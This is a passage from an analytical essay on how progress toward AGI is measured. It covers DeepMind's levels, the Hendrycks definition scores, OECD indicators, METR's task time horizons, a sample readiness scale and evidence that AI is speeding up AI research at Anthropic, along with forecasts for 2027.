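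Morris and colleagues did not propose a benchmark or specify which tasks a general system must master. They also set no exact share of tasks it must pass, saying only that the share should be very high and probably below 100 percent. Showing that a system has not reached a level, by finding ordinary tasks it fails, is therefore easier than showing that it has. They hoped the levels would help people communicate "where we are along the path to AGI", but they did not estimate how long moving between levels would take. They warned that progress might be uneven, because a system that learns to acquire new skills could advance much faster.

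The paper's 2025 update still rates AI as Emerging AGI, as Todd notes in *Do we already have AGI?* That looks out of date, because mathematics, once one of the models' weak subjects, is now one of their best. But without an agreed test, a higher rating would also be a matter of opinion. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker NVIDIA, posted "AGI has arrived" about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The AI researcher Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*.

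### Which people to compare with

In March 2026, DeepMind published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, in which Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) list ten abilities that tests should cover: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking), executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. For each ability, testers would give the same tasks to an AI system and a representative sample of people, and see where the system falls among them. In the announcement, Burnell and Kelly (2026) write that it is hard to know how close AGI is because tools for measuring general intelligence are lacking. Many of the tests did not exist yet, so DeepMind launched a public competition to build them, with $200,000 in prizes.

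The comparison group has changed since 2023 from skilled adults to a cross-section of the population, which could change a system's rating a lot. A model that writes code about as well as a weak professional might be at the 20th percentile of programmers, which is below Competent, but it would be above the 95th percentile of all adults, because most people can't program. Todd points out that employers hire specialists, not people chosen at random, which favours using the skilled group to judge whether AI can do people's jobs. The representative group is better suited to judging whether a machine has an ordinary person's range of abilities.

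Percentiles also rank a system against people without measuring how much better one performance is than another. If nearly all professional proofreaders catch between 95 and 97 percent of errors, a tiny improvement could lift a system from the 50th percentile to the 99th. In chess, a person needs years of study to make the same climb. A system can therefore pass through several levels quickly on one task and slowly on another, mainly because human skill varies more on some tasks than on others.

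Another objection is to the scale's division of systems into narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, replace it with five levels of generality, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied they are. This is closer to the European Commission's readiness-versus-generality charts, which also treat generality as a matter of degree. Five levels seem better for tracking progress, since nearly everything that has happened in AI since 2023 falls within the original scale's single "general" column.

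*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) sets numerical thresholds, in contrast to Morris and colleagues' open questions. Its second level, "self-improving AI", requires a system to keep gaining ability in at least one field for seven consecutive days, with an auditable record of the changes. A numerical threshold leaves less room for argument over whether a system has passed, but the choice of seven days still needs its own justification.

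### Ten abilities and one percentage

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They base their test on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built up by studying which test results tend to go together. The theory's broad abilities became ten domains, worth 10 points each:

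| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Each domain is divided into parts that are scored separately. In on-the-spot reasoning, for instance, induction is worth 4 points and planning 1. The framework describes tasks and gives examples but has no fixed set of questions, so a tester can switch to new ones when a developer has trained a model on the old ones. Because people do the grading, two graders may give the same model different scores, a problem that readiness assessments share.

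Hendrycks and colleagues have published no newer official scores, and in August 2026 their project page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Other researchers still rely on the original table, including in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, published in November 2026.

GPT-5's zero for long-term memory storage is the most important number in the table. It means that the model could not retain what it learned from one session to the next, such as an address the user mentioned earlier in the day. Yet a zero in this category lowers the overall score by only 10 points. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system could score 90 percent overall and still have a kind of amnesia that severely limits what it can do.

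Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system scoring 90 percent on speed and zero on memory storage still gets 9 points towards AGI for its speed. He doubts that anyone should call such a system generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues had already conceded part of this. They describe their equal weights as one reasonable choice among many, and recommend publishing the scores for all ten domains alongside the total.

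The apparent distance to AGI depends a good deal on the weights. If memory storage counted for 30 percent and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, GPT-5's score would drop from 57 to 44 and GPT-4's from 27 to 21. GPT-5 would still be well ahead of GPT-4, but less than halfway to AGI.

Replacing the average doesn't solve the problem either. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, which is a reason to use the weakest-link rule. Under that rule both models score 0, and the scale would show no progress between them. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also criticizes the ordinary average. One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten percentages and takes the tenth root, so that a very low score in one domain pulls the total down sharply. GPT-5's geometric mean is also 0, because it scores 0 on memory storage. If that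 score rose to 10 percent, the geometric mean would jump to 49, while the ordinary average would rise only from 57 to 58. Neither increase sensibly measures how much closer that small gain would bring AGI.

Hendrycks and colleagues do claim that their scores measure a gap, writing that the totals "concretely quantify both rapid progress and the substantial gap remaining before AGI". The totals are not a reliable basis for predicting when that gap will close, because 23 of the 43 points GPT-5 lacks are in memory storage, memory retrieval and speed, where it did no better than GPT-4. GPT-5 gained 30 points in about two and a half years, and at that pace the remaining 43 would take about three and a half more, until early 2029. Projecting that date means assuming that progress elsewhere will carry over to the three domains that did not improve. Hendrycks and colleagues said only that a score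 of 100 percent was unlikely within a year.

Later models can recall earlier conversations by saving notes and searching them, so it is unclear what the memory tests should measure. Under DeepMind's first principle, only the result matters, so a model that recalls yesterday's address from a saved note has remembered it. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they can make a system look more general than it is. One example they give is loading a whole collection of program code into a model's working memory, which takes a lot of computation and fails when a task builds up weeks of material. The disagreement matters most for long jobs, because a searchable note is enough to recall an address but may not be enough for a model to get better at the work, as a new employee does.

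### The OECD's indicators and OpenAI's stages

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, does not calculate a total score, so it does not need to choose weights. *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* (2025) has nine separate scales: language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition and critical thinking, knowledge and memory, vision, manipulation of objects, and robotic intelligence. Each scale runs from 1 to 5, where 5 means full human equivalence. More than 50 experts worked on the scales over five years.

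The experts rate AI on what systems can do "accurately and consistently", a stricter standard than a single success. All nine ratings were at level 2 or 3, with language at 3 and problem solving at 2. The experts finalised the ratings in November 2024, before most of the progress in reasoning and software agents, so they are now more useful as a baseline than as a description of current AI. The OECD calls the scales a beta version. It also drafted a tenth scale, for consciousness, but published it only in a technical report.

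*The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026) uses the scales to measure the gap between AI and particular jobs, by comparing AI's levels with the abilities each occupation needs. A translator's work depends mostly on language and a plumber's on vision and manipulation, so the same AI can be close to one job and far from the other. The OECD gives no date for AI reaching level 5, and adds that the actual effects will depend on regulation, how organisations adapt and what societies choose.

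OpenAI's scale is much simpler. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that the company had shown its staff five stages:

| Stage | Name | What the AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots | Hold a conversation |
| 2 | Reasoners | Solve problems at a human level |
| 3 | Agents | Take actions on a user's behalf |
| 4 | Innovators | Help with invention |
| 5 | Organisations | Do the work of a whole organisation |

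At the time, OpenAI placed itself at stage 1 and close to stage 2. When it released its first reasoning model, o1, two months later, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said stage 2 had arrived. By late 2026, agents are ordinary products and AI systems have produced new results in mathematics, so one could argue for stage 3 or even stage 4. It is hard to be more definite because the stages are short labels with no tests or pass marks. "Help with invention" could apply to a model that suggests an experiment or one that runs a laboratory.

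AI also may not reach OpenAI's stages in order, because they describe different kinds of work. A model might make discoveries in mathematics, where a computer can check each proof, before it can reliably book a trip. The order of readiness levels is fairly predictable because each test repeats the last one under harder conditions.

### How long a task a model can do

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) measures progress by task length instead of stages. It introduced the 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes to complete tasks that a given model completes with a 50 percent success rate.

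They get the figure in three steps, which METR describes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. First, METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Next, a model attempts each task six times. Finally, the researchers fit a curve to the results, which in a simple form is

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵇ)

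Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's horizon, and *b* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half.

A two-hour horizon refers to the difficulty of the task, though people often take it to mean that the AI can work alone for two hours. A model that succeeds is usually several times faster than a person. A model with this horizon doesn't have an even chance at every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

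METR initially found that the horizon doubled about every seven months, a factor of 3.3 a year. For more recent models the doubling time is nearer four months, a factor of 8 a year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the horizon at about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later.

But the 95 percent confidence interval for those 12 hours runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because Opus 4.6 could do most of the tasks, leaving few long ones to distinguish it from a better model. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a warning that figures above 16 hours are unreliable on that set of tasks. At most, the older tasks can establish that today's leading models probably have horizons longer than 16 hours.

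Unlike a level or a percentage, a horizon can be projected forward with simple arithmetic. Going from 12 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about 7.4 doublings, which is two and a half years if each doubling takes four months and more than four years if each takes seven. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as Transformer reports in *Against the METR graph*. The essay *METR Time Horizons* puts growth at tenfold a year and treats this as a sign that AGI is about three years away.

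On 14 January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80 percent chance that it would exceed 15. The older trend pointed to somewhat less than 20. Less than two months later, with Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, she wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative. The trend was right about the direction but too slow about the pace. This kind of error can be detected only when a forecast has a date, and nobody had attached dates to DeepMind's levels.

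### How firm the hours are

The growth rate seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated both in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but the horizons were much less stable. Just counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent. If METR's professionals were consistently as fast or as slow as individual workers can be, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possible bias that remains untested.

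Other checks also suggest that a forecaster can say with some confidence how fast models improve on tasks of this kind, but should be wary of reading much into the current horizon in hours. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20 percent, while those of older models changed less. Horizons calculated from another benchmark, WeirdML, have doubled about every five months but are almost four times as long as METR's.

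Each doubling of the time horizon may not represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that took people between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any more difficult for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with each doubling of the time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Horizons could have risen rapidly for a while simply because models were moving through the 2-to-30-minute range.

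Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that this problem affects every measure of AI, much as Kujawski argued about averages of readiness levels. Without a scale of capability that has equal steps, nobody can say whether progress is speeding up or stalling. Researchers can still rank models, and an hour of human work is a real unit, but there is no unit for the ability a model needs to do that work.

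The choice of tasks matters even more. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. The people timed on them start without background knowledge, as a new freelancer would. METR found that models do worse on messier tasks, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. It cautions that progress on other kinds of work may not have accelerated.

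*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style time horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google on the work their own staff give to AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the horizons estimated for the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam converted the horizons from scores on a different index instead of using METR's own measurements.

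Given METR's warnings about messy work, a gap like this is expected and doesn't show that the chart is wrong. How much the gap matters for forecasts depends on whether it is growing. A factor of 40 is a little over five doublings, so if horizons in real work also doubled every four months, they would trail the chart by less than two years. But Naam reports that between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. If that continues, it could take much longer than the chart suggests before AI can do long projects at work.

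### When the tests run out

Every measure based on tests eventually stops being useful, and METR's has done so before it could be replaced. Long tasks are expensive to write and slow to time, because someone has to spend days or weeks on each one. METR and Epoch AI built a set of longer programming tasks called MirrorCode, but new models could do part of it before it was finished.

In the title of METR's latest update, published in November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues write that the abilities relevant to AI research "are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure". The update adds tasks that would take people much longer, and some that require judgement. Newsroom America, relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, writes in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that some abilities are still growing exponentially. But when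 METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, and models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

Adding open-ended tasks makes the measure more relevant to AGI but less precise. A computer can check whether a program runs, but METR's staff had to judge whether a test design was useful, and another group might have been more lenient. NASA's reviewers face the same tradeoff between a laboratory measurement that anyone can repeat and a realistic demonstration that needs interpretation.

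### Right once and right every time

METR's headline figure describes tasks that a model fails half the time, a failure rate that would be too high for an aircraft part. In the formula above, if *b* is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon reaches 80 percent success only on tasks of 3 hours or less, and 99 percent only on tasks of about 7 minutes or less. The true figures depend on the curve's steepness. METR publishes horizons for 80 percent but not for 99, because that would take many more tasks, and a few faulty ones could ruin the result. If 2 percent of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in their instructions, no model could reach 99 percent. METR expects the trend at higher reliability to be similar, but it hasn't been able to check.

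A model can also be reliable at some tasks near its 50 percent horizon. In METR's tests, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third of the tasks near its horizon. To rely on the model for those tasks, a user would have to know in advance which they are, and the horizon doesn't show that.

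## Whether AGI meets the conditions a readiness scale needs

The engineers who put terrain-relative navigation at level 6 in 2015 already agreed on what they were building and how they would know whether it worked. Without that agreement, the 6 would have been little help to anyone planning a Mars landing. A readiness level is informative to the extent that six conditions hold:

| Condition | How the Mars navigation method met it |
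|---|---|
| A specified end product | A system that locates a lander as accurately as the mission needs |
| A list of the parts it needs | A camera, a stored map, matching software and a fast enough computer |
| A known operational environment | The descent to the surface of Mars |
| Tests that settle each step | A helicopter flight in which the prototype either matched images in real time or failed to |
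| Steps taken in order | Recorded data, then a prototype, a helicopter, a rocket and Mars |
| Past cases that tie steps to time | Dates from earlier aerospace technologies, though only a few |

A scale can be useful without fully meeting all six conditions. Even NASA had few past cases, and its engineers still used the levels to plan tests. AGI falls short on nearly every condition in the table, but by very different amounts.

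### What would count as finished

An engineer who wanted a specification for AGI could use an existing definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which has ten scored domains. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja, who helped write the definition, and Hiscott (2025) use it to argue that AI is already about halfway to AGI. They expect the rest to take mostly ordinary research and engineering, much as a project manager might describe the work left on a satellite.

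Other people would specify AGI differently. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics", according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* A later proposal, the coffee test, requires a machine to walk into a stranger's home and make coffee. The ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues are all mental, so a system could score 100 percent without being able to grease a car or make coffee. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, doubt that better wording would help, because researchers also dispute what "intelligence" and "generality" mean.

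Kapoor and Narayanan go further in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025). They argue that even if everyone accepted one threshold, crossing it would not suddenly change what AI can do or how it affects the world, so a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give businesses and governments no reason to act. They also ask why, if AGI is a momentous achievement, it wouldn't be obvious when someone had built it.

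After another year and a half of rapid progress, the two returned to the subject with a third colleague in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations will adapt more slowly, and that this will determine how quickly AI affects society. If AI finds promising drugs much faster, for example, patients will still wait years for clinical trials unless someone also finds a way to speed up the trials. A health minister therefore could not use a level 9 rating for AGI to predict when the drugs would arrive.

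One reply is that people can measure progress toward a vague goal. A doctor can tell that a patient is recovering without being able to define perfect health. Epoch AI compared four measures of AI progress and found strong evidence in three that progress had sped up since 2023, a result that doesn't depend on any definition of AGI. In the same data, reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, appear to have been improving two to three times as fast as other models.

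The reply is right about progress made so far, but measuring the distance left requires an endpoint. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is also stronger against treating one day as the arrival of AGI than against watching for large changes, since a gradual change can still be very large. AGI in the ordinary sense therefore fails the condition, but a particular written definition can meet it, so anyone who gives AGI a level has to say which definition they used.

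### Abilities are not parts

Hendrycks and colleagues, Google DeepMind and the OECD have each listed what an AGI needs. These lists can partly serve as a list of critical technologies. For instance, GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, which showed researchers where a large gap was.

But the lists don't match. The OECD's includes robotics and handling objects, which the other two leave out, and DeepMind's includes social cognition, which has no domain of its own in Hendrycks and colleagues' table. More importantly, they list abilities rather than parts that can be built and tested separately. An engineer can build and test a hinge before bolting it to a panel, but AI developers train one model on a great deal of data and then find out what it can do, including how well it reasons and uses language.

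Sometimes a model develops abilities that nobody planned for. In 2020 OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict the next word in a text. The model could also translate sentences and do simple sums after seeing a few examples, although nobody had built a component for either task. A reviewer looking for a translation component in 2019 would have found nothing to rate and might have concluded that general-purpose translation was far away.

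Hardware lists can be wrong too. A list written in May 1961 would have left out Apollo's lunar module. But once NASA had chosen that design, engineers could list what it needed. Researchers still can't list what most of a language model's abilities require, even after the model has them. AGI therefore meets the condition only in part. Lists of the abilities it should have are useful for examining a finished system but are a poor guide to what remains to be built, and one new training method could fill several gaps at once or none.

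### Where it has to work

The operational environment for office work is a computer with an internet connection, which every AI developer has, so it is easier to reach than orbit. This also makes the last few levels much faster to complete. JPL needed six years to get from level 6 to level 9, partly because each mission needs its own hardware, whereas an AI developer can copy a trained model at little cost and give millions of people access at once. ChatGPT had tens of millions of users within months of its release.

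However, when AI fails at work, the cause is usually the missing information, unwritten rules and awkward cases in the work itself, and rarely the computer. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that did well when its developer validated it and much worse in hospitals.

In November 2026, Epoch AI's staff gave six leading models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, tasks from Epoch's own work. According to Epoch's *Our latest work*, none met the standard Epoch expects of employees, although those two have the highest scores on its index of AI capabilities. One organisation's tasks are a small sample, and its standard may be high, but the result is a reason not to treat a benchmark score as a measure of how well a model would do in the workplace.

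Testing in real conditions also takes time, and copying a model doesn't shorten it. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss Narayanan's idea that developers of products such as self-driving cars must wait for failures before they can learn from them, and that people may not want to be the test subjects. This is manageable for a product built for one job, where the environment is known. AGI is supposed to work anywhere, so it would need this testing for every kind of work, and nobody can list in advance the conditions most likely to make it fail.

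### Tests, order and history

Some tests of AI, such as a computer's check of a proof, are as decisive as any in engineering. But good tests of AI stop being useful once systems improve enough, as METR found with its programming tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which AI systems try to reproduce the results of research papers. They succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they had reached the highest level the benchmark could measure. By contrast, a vacuum chamber tests the hundredth hinge as severely as the first.

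Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. They had AI agents do open-ended AI research and sent the resulting papers to expert reviewers, who firmly rejected them. These were first results, and the team plans to repeat the experiment with newer models. For now, tests can show whether AI has reached each step on a readiness scale for a large and growing set of tasks, but not for much of the work an AGI would have to do.

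A model developed for one use goes through the steps in order. Developers try it in the laboratory, then with their own staff, and then release it. The order fails for AGI because one model has many uses. When millions of people already rely on a model to write emails, which is evidence for level 9, nobody may have tried it on a task that some user will attempt next week. The early steps for one ability come after the late steps for another, so the model has no single place in the sequence.

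The remaining condition is past cases, and AGI has none because nobody has built one. The nearest cases are narrower goals, such as beating the world chess champion, which a program did in 1997. But separate programs reached those goals one at a time, and the goals that come to mind tend to be the ones that somebody reached. Without past cases, experts can look at the same systems and disagree widely. Khoja and Hiscott were responding to Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who had said in 2025 that AGI was around a decade away. Even in aeronautics, which has records of past cases, forecasts based on them were only rough.

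### A sample scale, for illustration

A funding agency that still wanted a nine-step scale for AGI might use one like the following. Nobody uses this scale, and it is included only to show how much a rating depends on the goal.

| Level | What someone has shown |
|---|---|
| 1 | A finding that might lead to general ability in machines |
| 2 | A written design for a general system, with a stated goal |
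| 3 | One system that learns several unrelated kinds of task |
| 4 | One system that does simplified tasks from across the goal's whole range |
| 5 | The same for realistic tasks, with missing information and changing instructions |
| 6 | A near-final system that meets the goal's standard on a broad sample of new tasks in simulated workplaces |
| 7 | A near-final system that meets the standard in a variety of real workplaces |
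| 8 | A finished system that passes independent tests across the whole range, many times over |
| 9 | A finished system that has met the standard in ordinary use for a year |

Reasonable people might call either of two goals AGI. The first is to match the median skilled adult on most mental tasks, which is close to what Morris and colleagues call Competent AGI. The second is to do a skilled employee's whole job in any office occupation, including getting better at it over months. The table rates the leading models of December 2026 against both.

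| Goal | Most plausible level | Defensible range | Main obstacle to a higher rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the median skilled adult on most mental tasks | 7 | 5–9 | Nobody has compared the models with skilled adults on a broad enough sample of tasks |
| Do a skilled employee's whole job in any office occupation | 4 | 3–5 | The models fall short on realistic work, and learning on the job over months is largely undemonstrated |

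People already use these models for most kinds of mental work, which favours level 7 under the first goal. A lenient reviewer could argue for level 9 on the same grounds, while a strict one would stop at level 5 because the comparison required for level 6 has not taken place.

The models reach level 4 under the second goal because they can do simplified versions of many office tasks. Epoch's trial and the rejected research papers count against a 5. The goal covers every office occupation, though a reviewer who gave a 5 would probably point to software companies, where AI does best. One who gave a 3 would say that nobody has shown AI learning a job, even in simplified form.

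The most plausible ratings are three levels apart, and the extremes are six apart. When reviewers disagree about the same piece of hardware, they usually differ by one level. If the agency released money at level 6, the same models would qualify under one definition of AGI but not the other, so an applicant could become eligible by rewording the definition.

### Automating AI research instead

A narrower goal avoids some of these problems. Several companies want AI that can do AI research, and they have a practical reason to know when they have it. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, defines its milestones by what such a company would choose:

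| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks |

The first two describe a product much more clearly than "AGI" does. No company would run the test, since it would have to dismiss its staff or take away their AI, so outsiders must infer the answer from other evidence. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* instead proposes a measure with a unit. An AI provides a fivefold acceleration if it is as useful to the company as having its employees work five times faster. That doesn't make research five times faster, because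 researchers also need computing power for experiments.

The setting is unusually well known, too. An AI company develops its models where they will do the research, so the laboratory is also the operational environment. People already do this work, which makes it easier to list. Epoch AI divided it into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Its staff compiled the list from the research literature and brainstorming, and invited others to point out omissions.

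### Twenty-six percent of the work

Anthropic applied Epoch's automation levels to itself. The company says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it wants to show the public how far AI is building the next version of itself. Its headline figure was that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI R&D work in August 2026, as Campbell (2026) reported that September in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The figure had been under 1 percent in February.

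IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic rated AI's contribution to its model development. Anthropic sampled work records, chat messages and other documents from July 2026 and extracted about 15,000 development tasks. It sorted them into a tree of 542 headings, including 378 at the most detailed tier. Claude then investigated how staff carry out each kind of task and how much AI contributes, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. AI "leads" a task at level 4, where it does most of the work from a general instruction while people supervise. At level 5, AI does the task without any people, but no task had reached that level.

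This is the nearest thing in AI to a readiness assessment, with a parts list, defined levels and a date. Its obvious weakness is that Anthropic used Claude to judge how much Claude does. Nothing suggests that Claude inflated the figure, but a grader from the same family may share the blind spots of the model it grades. GAO would want outside experts to rate a sample of the same tasks.

The jump from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months may also exaggerate the change. More than 90 percent of the work was at the "collaboration" level or above in August, so over 64 percent of it was just one level below "leads". A modest improvement in the model or slightly more generous grading could therefore raise the figure a lot.

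The share of research work that AI does also doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The real effect could be larger, because AI also helps with most of the remaining tasks, or smaller, because people have to check what it did.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

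METR tried to measure the speed directly. A small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's performance data, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that growth in computing power did not explain the change. It tentatively estimated that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

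The factor of two is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Because of the redactions, readers can't check most of the reasoning behind the conclusion.

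Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling would imply for the researchers. Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better methods. If overall progress doubles with no extra growth in computing power, better methods must be arriving perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding those methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, and only labour speeds up, then

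speed-up in labour = (speed-up in new methods)²

which gives a factor of 4 to 9. Cotra raises this to about 10, since the easy discoveries run out sooner when people make them faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12.

Both numbers are uncertain, although they appear to agree well. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that a fivefold speed-up in labour would be enough to double progress. It also quotes an Anthropic estimate that doubling progress would take about ten times the fourfold productivity gain the company had observed, or a factor of about 40. These estimates of how productivity converts into progress differ by a factor of eight. METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey, which relied on self-reports, for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

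Even so, the acceleration is probably real. METR's team saw far more than outsiders usually do and was free to publish a less dramatic conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July. It is much less certain how large the acceleration is and whether it extends to work without clear answers.

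### Forecasts for 2027

Five days after METR published, the AI Futures Project moved its predicted dates earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. It gives Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. Before the update, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected faster progress than anyone else in the group, had given even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher arriving before 2029.

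They took METR's figures to mean that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. (Four fifths of a doubling, if the causes multiply, is 2^0.8, or about 1.74.) Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at under 4 percent. They then estimated the date of a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
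| Extend the recent trend in "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on Epoch's capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

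The dates agree fairly well, but the methods aren't independent. They rely heavily on evidence from one company, and several depend on METR's estimate. If the true acceleration were 1.4 instead of 2, and AI caused the same share of it, AI's contribution would be about 1.3. The full model would then provide much less support for early 2027.

All but the last method also assume that a trend continues until the job is finished, which depends largely on the part of research that people still do. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test of whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51 percent in November 2025 to 64 percent in April 2026. This is evidence of improving judgement, though picking points where people were struggling may favour the model. Kapoor and colleagues'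 rejected papers are evidence on the other side. Both results can be right, because choosing one good step with a person in charge is much easier than running a whole project alone, which a Superhuman AI Researcher has to do.

The forecasters' record is mixed. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later revised to about 75 percent. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, were relying less on METR's time horizon, since nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Their dates barely changed that month.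 In November, they forecast an earlier date for a harder milestone than they had recently given for the easier one.

It is sensible to change a forecast when strong evidence arrives, and the group publishes its errors, which few forecasters do. But shifts this large within a year show that the dates have little basis. Lifland and colleagues say that they published quickly, may have made modelling errors, and could not firmly identify why their earlier model was wrong. They also want companies to pause, so they hope the condition attached to their forecast will not be met.

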